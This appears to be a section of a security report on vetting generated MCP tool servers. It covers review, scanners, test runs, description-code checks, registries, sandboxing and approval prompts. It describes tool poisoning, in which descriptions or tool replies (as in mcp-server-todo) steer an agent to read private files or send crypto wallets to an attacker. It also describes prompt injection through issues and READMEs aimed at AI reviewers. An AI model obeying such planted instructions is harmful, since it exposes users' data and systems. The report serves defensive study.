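A team that reviews generated code can keep evidence of the review. TODO Group (2026), a community for people who manage open-source work in organizations, described a workflow that requires a set number of human approvals for each change and prevents people from merging their own changes. The workflow stores the approvals as signed attestations that remain with the code. As with Source Level 4, these attestations show who approved a change but not how carefully that person read it.

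### AI reviewers

AI reviewers could do better than people who rush the review or skip it. When Sun and colleagues asked their agents to review vulnerable code the agents had just written, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. The agents could evidently recognize many flaws that they had not avoided while writing. It would therefore be worthwhile to add a separate security review to a generator, and the review would take little time compared with the conversion itself.

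The agents still missed about three in ten vulnerabilities. The test covered only code known to be vulnerable, so it did not measure how often the agents would raise false alarms about safe code. If there were too many false alarms, a person would still have to read the wrapper to decide which warnings to believe.

The repository under review can also mislead an AI reviewer. More than half of the attacks Nakibly and Babo found in issues and pull requests targeted the agents maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run automated jobs. If the reviewer reads the same README as the generator, one misleading passage could affect both. If they also use the same model, they may miss the same problems.

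AI review does not count towards SLSA Level 4, because trusted persons must be human. However, a project at Level 3 could add its own rule requiring AI review and record in its attestations that every revision passed. Combining AI review with a human decision, as Docker's catalogue does, seems a better use of limited human attention than asking people to read everything, provided that the human reviewers do not simply approve whatever the AI recommends.

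### Sending the wrapper to the maintainers

If SymPy's maintainers read and accepted the pull request that Code2MCP prepares, the wrapper would become source under SLSA's definition. It would also have an official repository, and maintainers who know SymPy well might notice the unchecked call to `sympify`. For a reputable project, this is the best available way to address the lack of review.

Maintainers accept many pull requests from agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that 71.5% of 33,596 agent pull requests had been merged, ranging from 43.0% for Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex. Half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests took less than an hour. Some of those changes were probably small, but an hour is a short time to review a new server carefully.

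The average probably overstates how often projects would merge wrappers. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on whether projects merged them. A wrapper would often come from a stranger and add a server that the maintainers had not asked for and would then have to maintain. Code2MCP's evaluation counts successful conversions but does not report how many upstream projects accepted the result.

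If the pull request came from an outsider, Source Level 4 would require two trusted people to review it, so one maintainer's acceptance would not be enough. Many small projects do not have two trusted reviewers. The user would also have to wait for the decision and then install the accepted version.

Sending the wrapper upstream for the maintainer to review could work well for SymPy, but it offers no protection when the repository's owner is the attacker. The attacker would then review the pull request and would have every reason to accept a wrapper that brings agents to the malicious code.

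## Checks on what a tool server does and limits on what it can reach

A tool server's author can change what it does after a reviewer has checked it. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) reports that postmark-mcp, an npm tool server that let agents send email, had a clean history over fifteen releases before an update began to leak users' messages. The update added the attacker as a hidden recipient of every email, and the package had about 1,600 downloads before its removal in September 2025, according to Osorio.

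The attacker was the server's own author, so provenance for the malicious release could have been as accurate as for the fifteen before it. To catch such a change, someone has to examine what each new release does. Scanners, test runs and comparisons of a tool's description with its code can help, and containment limits the damage from whatever they miss.

### Scanning the code

A code scanner examines a program without running it. The simplest scanners search the text for suspicious patterns, such as a command that passes a string to the operating system. More complex ones trace where a tool's arguments end up, or ask a language model to judge the code.

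*Same Name, Different Server* reports a census that ran a pattern scanner on the source code of 14,353 MCP servers. A manual check of 294 of the alerts found that 56% were correct, though the share varied greatly by type of problem.

| Type of problem | Correct alerts |
|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 93% |
| Passing a caller's credential on to another service | 79% |
| Server open to the network without authentication | 71% |
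| Fetching web addresses without checking them | 71% |
| Careless handling of passwords or keys | 38% |
| Broader access than the tool needs | 24% |
| Command or code injection | 17% |

A pattern scanner can detect a missing version number from the text alone, but whether an argument can run as a command depends on what the rest of the program does with it. Pattern scanners are therefore weakest on the type of flaw that a wrapper is most likely to introduce, and they can miss it altogether. For example, a scanner that looks only for Python's built-in evaluation functions would not flag the unchecked call to `sympify` in the SymPy tool `solve_equation`.

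Newer scanners are more accurate. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes SCAN-MCP, which reported 150 problems in a random sample of 100 servers. The researchers confirmed 124 of them (83%) in a sandbox. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a tool that traces data through the code and then tests the possible flaws it finds on the running server. It flagged 120 of 130 vulnerable servers and none of 130 servers without known flaws of this kind. The ten it missed had flaws that it does not yet cover, including code injection, so it might miss the problem in `solve_equation` too.

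SCAN-MCP and VIPER-MCP look for mistakes by honest programmers. Malicious code is harder to find because its author tries to hide it. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads. Like tool servers, skills can do harm through both text and code.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
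| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.55% |
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| A simple classifier based on word frequencies | 95.6% | 62.4% |

None of these scanners would be much use for approving servers on its own. A clean result from either of the two that rarely flag anything is almost no evidence of safety, and the word classifier would reject most harmless skills. The classifier was tested on skills from sources that were not in its training data, and a scanner checking a newly generated server would be in the same position.

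### Watching a server run

In a test run, a tester starts the server in an isolated environment, calls its tools and records which files it opens, which programs it starts and where it connects. This reveals disguised code if the code acts during the test. The malware in dforge-mcp ran at launch, so a test run would have had a good chance of recording its downloads.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) applied this method to AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Its system, ModelShield, raised no false alarms in the main evaluation. In later use, it detected one malicious model within an hour of its upload, when the model already had 126 downloads.

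ModelShield observes only the code that runs during the test. It misses malware that activates only in particular situations, targets an operating system other than Linux, or needs a package that the test machine lacks. The researchers recommend using it with scanners, which catch some of these cases but raise many more false alarms.

The first fifteen releases of postmark-mcp were not malicious, so testing them would have found nothing wrong. Testing the malicious update could have revealed the extra recipient, but only if the tester had used a stand-in for the email service and inspected the messages it received.

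Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, combined test runs with code analysis in a detector called Connor. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each tool's description and works out what the tool is supposed to do.
2. The model writes realistic user requests that should lead an agent to call the tool.
3. An agent carries out those requests in a simulated application, while Connor records its actions and summarizes the code that ran.
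4. Another model compares the actions with the tool's purpose and allows them, issues a warning or blocks the server.

Without the code summaries, the share of malicious servers that Connor caught fell from 91.1% to 28.4%, because much of the harmful behaviour did not appear in the tools' inputs and outputs.

Huang and colleagues compared Connor with three other scanners on 134 malicious and 130 harmless servers. They then ran all four on 1,672 servers from public marketplaces.

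| Scanner | Malicious test servers caught | Correct alerts in the test | Marketplace servers flagged | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor | 91.1% | 98.4% | 9 | 2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 91.0% | 81.8% | 165 | 2 |
| MCPScan | 69.4% | 75.0% | 577 | 2 |
| MCP-Scan | 58.2% | 60.5% | 212 | 0 |

Connor's alerts were almost always right in the test but mostly wrong in the marketplaces. This is because half of the test servers were malicious, but malicious servers seem to be rare in practice. If one server in a thousand is malicious and a scanner wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about ten out of eleven alerts will be false even if the scanner catches every malicious server. A person can still investigate nine alerts by hand, but few people would investigate 577 to find two malicious servers.

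The test results probably overstate how well Connor detects malicious servers. Huang and colleagues wrote 114 of the malicious servers themselves. Connor missed nine of 20 that other researchers had written, although eight of the nine used attacks it was not designed to detect, such as returning false information.

Connor also requires servers to run without setup. Only 1,802 of 13,526 marketplace servers did so and were written in a suitable language. The rest include many that need a password or access key, and an attacker could steal the most from these. For example, someone would have to configure an email server like postmark-mcp first.

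Generated servers might cause more false alarms than others. Some of Connor's false alarms arose when a tool failed because a dependency was missing and the agent improvised, for example by downloading the dependency. Missing dependencies are among the most common faults in generated servers.

### Comparing descriptions with code

A tool's description is a claim about its behaviour, so a checker can compare it with the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DCIChecker, which collects the code behind each tool and asks a language model whether the description matches.

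The model's accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. When asked only whether the description and code were consistent, the model caught 47% of the real mismatches. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alerts were wrong. DCIChecker asks both questions and has the model settle any disagreement between the answers. The answers disagreed for 38% of the real tools in the test.

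Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It found mismatches between the description and the code in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. In 35.4% of the mismatches, the most common type, the description overstated what the code did. About a quarter of the mismatches involved side effects that the description left out, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description.

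Most of these mismatches probably come from carelessness rather than malice. They still matter for vetting, because someone who approves a server based on its descriptions may not know what it actually does. General security scanners are not designed to find them. Of 197 confirmed mismatches, DCIChecker found 192, Agent Scan 50 and Semgrep 5.

However, the reported detection rate of 97.5% overstates how well DCIChecker would perform in ordinary use. The rate comes from a sample of 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, but in the full collection it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools had a mismatch. At that rate, DCIChecker would have missed nearly 400 mismatches in the full collection, and its detection rate would be about 83%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors.

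A generator could run this kind of check on its own output, since it writes both the description and the wrapper. DCIChecker follows calls through a project's own code to a depth of three, so it may miss what a library does further down. This is a serious limitation for a wrapper, which leaves most of the work to the upstream code and its dependencies. For example, DCIChecker might be unable to determine whether the ESM server's structure prediction works offline.

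A malicious server can also have an accurate description. Korolevski (2025), in *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI*, describes servers that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Their README stated, in Chinese, that they could run system commands and would connect to a specified address at startup. Comparing the README with the code would have revealed no contradiction, so someone would still have had to decide that a tool server should not do these things.

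### Descriptions that steer the agent

People read the descriptions of ordinary packages for information, but an agent's model treats a tool description as guidance on what to do. An attacker can therefore use the description to instruct the model to, for example, read a private file before using the tool. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The agent opens the file with tools it already has. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker can compromise a computer this way without running any malicious code in the server.

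Obvious tool poisoning seems to be rare. The scanner in *Same Name, Different Server* looked for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none in 14,353 servers, which puts the likely upper limit at about one server in 3,700. But it searched for wording like that in published demonstrations, so it could have missed instructions phrased differently.

The model also receives text from tool replies, not only from descriptions. One of the two malicious servers that Huang and colleagues found in the marketplaces, mcp-server-todo, posed as a to-do list. One of its tools returned a reply with instructions that led the agent to call another tool, which searched for cryptocurrency wallets and sent their contents to the attacker. A reviewer who read only the descriptions would have missed those instructions.

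Some scanners inspect only the list of tools that a server advertises. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested one such scanner, made by Cisco, which checks the list before an agent uses the server, and concluded that it could not replace detectors trained on evidence from running servers.

### Signed tool definitions

Several researchers have proposed signing tool descriptions so that nobody can change them unnoticed. Huang and colleagues summarize one such proposal, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which would add verified publisher identities, tool definitions that cannot change within a version, and explicit permissions. An agent's software could then detect when a description differs from the one its user approved.

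According to *Same Name, Different Server*, the official MCP registry does not record tool definitions, so it cannot show when they change. It does record each server's general description, packages and network address. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these, and half of those did so on the day they first appeared.

A signature on a tool description does not show that the description is true or that its instructions are harmless, and the code behind it can change while the description stays the same. For example, postmark-mcp's author could have kept a signed description such as "sends an email" unchanged, because the malicious version still sent the email.

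### Whether registries accept malicious uploads

Registries may not have made these checks before listing a server. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that 9 of 11 MCP registries accepted a malicious test server. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that they accepted it without review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

The nine acceptances and one refusal leave one registry unaccounted for. Neither summary describes what the test server contained. OX Security's technical advisory on the same research covers flaws in MCP software but not the registry test. The company also sells security products. The claim that most registries accepted the upload matches what OX Security published, but outsiders have little material to check it against.

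*MCP Artifact*, the public material for the paper *Beyond the Protocol*, describes test servers that researchers uploaded to MCP platforms. Three widely used platforms accepted them. The servers contained no working malicious code, and their documentation openly described the malicious intent they simulated. The researchers removed them straight after the study.

A malware scanner would therefore have had little to detect, but anyone who read the documentation should have asked questions. The test is good evidence that nobody read the submissions carefully, but weak evidence about whether the platforms' automatic checks would catch real malware.

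GitHub's registry can be strict partly because it is small. UpGuard, a security company, counts about 57 servers there, all official, compared with more than 16,500 on the unmoderated MCP.so. OX Security advises installing servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry. Someone who follows this advice cannot use a generated server unless the upstream project adopts it.

### Limiting what a server can reach

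Containment reduces the harm from a server that passes every check and still misbehaves. *Same Name, Different Server* notes that OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, ranks supply-chain compromise of tool integrations among the highest in its 2025 list of top risks for language-model applications. OX Security recommends running servers in a sandbox, refusing them full disk access unless they need it, and blocking unknown web addresses. Obot adds short-lived credentials and human approval for sensitive actions.

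A server in a container can access only the folders its user has shared with it. But containers on one machine share the core of the operating system, and a flaw in that core can let a program escape its container. WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs, can be stricter. A WebAssembly component starts with no access to files or the network, and the program that hosts it has to grant each kind of access separately. However, everything the server uses has to run in WebAssembly, which is easier for SymPy, which is written in Python, than for ESM, which relies on a large machine-learning library with many compiled parts.

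A network allowlist permits connections only to listed addresses. A narrow credential works for one purpose, such as reading a single calendar, and preferably expires soon. An approval step shows the user each tool call before it runs.

These measures protect a mathematics server much better than an email server.

| Limit | Server made from SymPy | postmark-mcp after the malicious update |
|---|---|---|
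| No access to private files | Keeps a hostile equation away from the user's files | Protects the files, but the server still receives every email it sends |
| No network | Stops the server from sending data out, and the mathematics still works | Stops the tool from working |
| Network allowlist | Unnecessary | Allows the hidden copy, because the email service itself delivers it |
| Narrow credential | Unnecessary | Protects other accounts, but has to allow sending email |
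| Approval of each call | Shows the user the equation | Shows the user the email before the server adds the hidden recipient |

The `sympify` flaw in a SymPy server would be a minor problem if the server had no network connection and no access to private files. But many useful tools need both private data and a way to send it out, and an attacker can use the same route. An email tool, for example, has to receive private text and send it somewhere. The AlphaGenome server needs an access key and a connection to Google's service. An allowlist would prevent it from sending that key to an unlisted address, but not from misusing the service itself.

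Even a server in a perfect sandbox can return text that leads the agent to act with its other tools, as mcp-server-todo did. The limits therefore also have to cover the agent and the other servers in its session. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* adds that an attacker inside a sandbox can still use the computer's processing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency, or relay network traffic through the computer.

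Code2MCP isolates the conversion but not the finished server, so users have to set up these limits themselves. ToolHive starts servers in containers, which gives users some protection even if the origin check fails.

### How often people approve tool calls

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined how 1,723 applications on GitHub let people control tool calls.

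| Control | Applications that have it |
|---|---|
| Logging of MCP activity | 90.8% |
| A list of enabled servers or tools | 77.2% |
| Approval by the user before a tool runs | 37.2% |

In the other 62.8%, an enabled tool runs as soon as the model calls it. A fifth of the applications had neither an approval step nor a list of enabled tools. Most of these kept logs, which can help an investigator afterwards but cannot stop a call.

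Majeed and colleagues counted applications, not users, and left out projects with fewer than ten stars. A few popular applications that ask for approval could have more users than hundreds of small ones that don't. But the researchers also counted an application as having an approval step even if its users could turn it off. A language model classified the applications, and 96.5% of the labels that the researchers checked by hand were correct.

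Software companies sometimes rely on user approval as their main defence. OX Security reported that attackers could get coding assistants to change the settings file that determines which local servers start. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic replied that this is not a valid vulnerability because it requires "explicit user permission for the file change". OX Security objects that users may approve such a change without knowing what it contains, and found that one assistant, Windsurf, made the change without asking.

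Permission to add a server is also different from permission for each call. A user who approved postmark-mcp only when adding it would have approved a server that did nothing wrong at the time.

### Tying a verdict to one exact server

A scan or test is useful only if the user then runs the same software. Provenance and signatures can help by tying a verdict to an artifact's hash. One form of this is SLSA's verification summary attestation. A trusted verifier examines evidence such as provenance, review records and scan results, decides whether the artifact meets a policy, and signs a short statement of the result. Users check that statement instead of repeating the verifier's work.

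For example, a company's security team could build the SymPy server as a container image, scan it, test it without a network connection and sign a summary stating that it passed. Employees' computers would start only images with such a summary. Changing even one line of the wrapper, editing a tool description stored in the image or rebuilding with a newer dependency would change the image's hash, and the summary would no longer apply.

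This works only if the hash covers everything that runs. If the team scanned just the server's package and a launcher then downloaded 69 other packages, the scan would miss most of the code that runs. For this reason, Obot recommends scanning the final image. It also recommends updating the catalogue entry only after review, so that users never receive a new version automatically.

The method does not work for remotely hosted servers, which give users no file to hash and also change quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 MCP servers reachable over the internet and found a churn rate of 41.6% in three days, so it warns that its findings may soon be out of date. Even if the software has not changed, a verdict can become outdated when someone discovers a flaw in one of its packages. The verifier therefore has to withdraw approvals when flaws are found, or give every approval an expiry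 date from the start.

With postmark-mcp, a summary for the fifteenth release would not have covered the malicious update, so computers that required a summary would have kept running the harmless version until a verifier examined the new one. A careful verifier comparing the two releases might have noticed the added recipient. A verifier who relied on a scanner that rarely detects malicious code would probably have signed a new summary, and the computers would have accepted the update.
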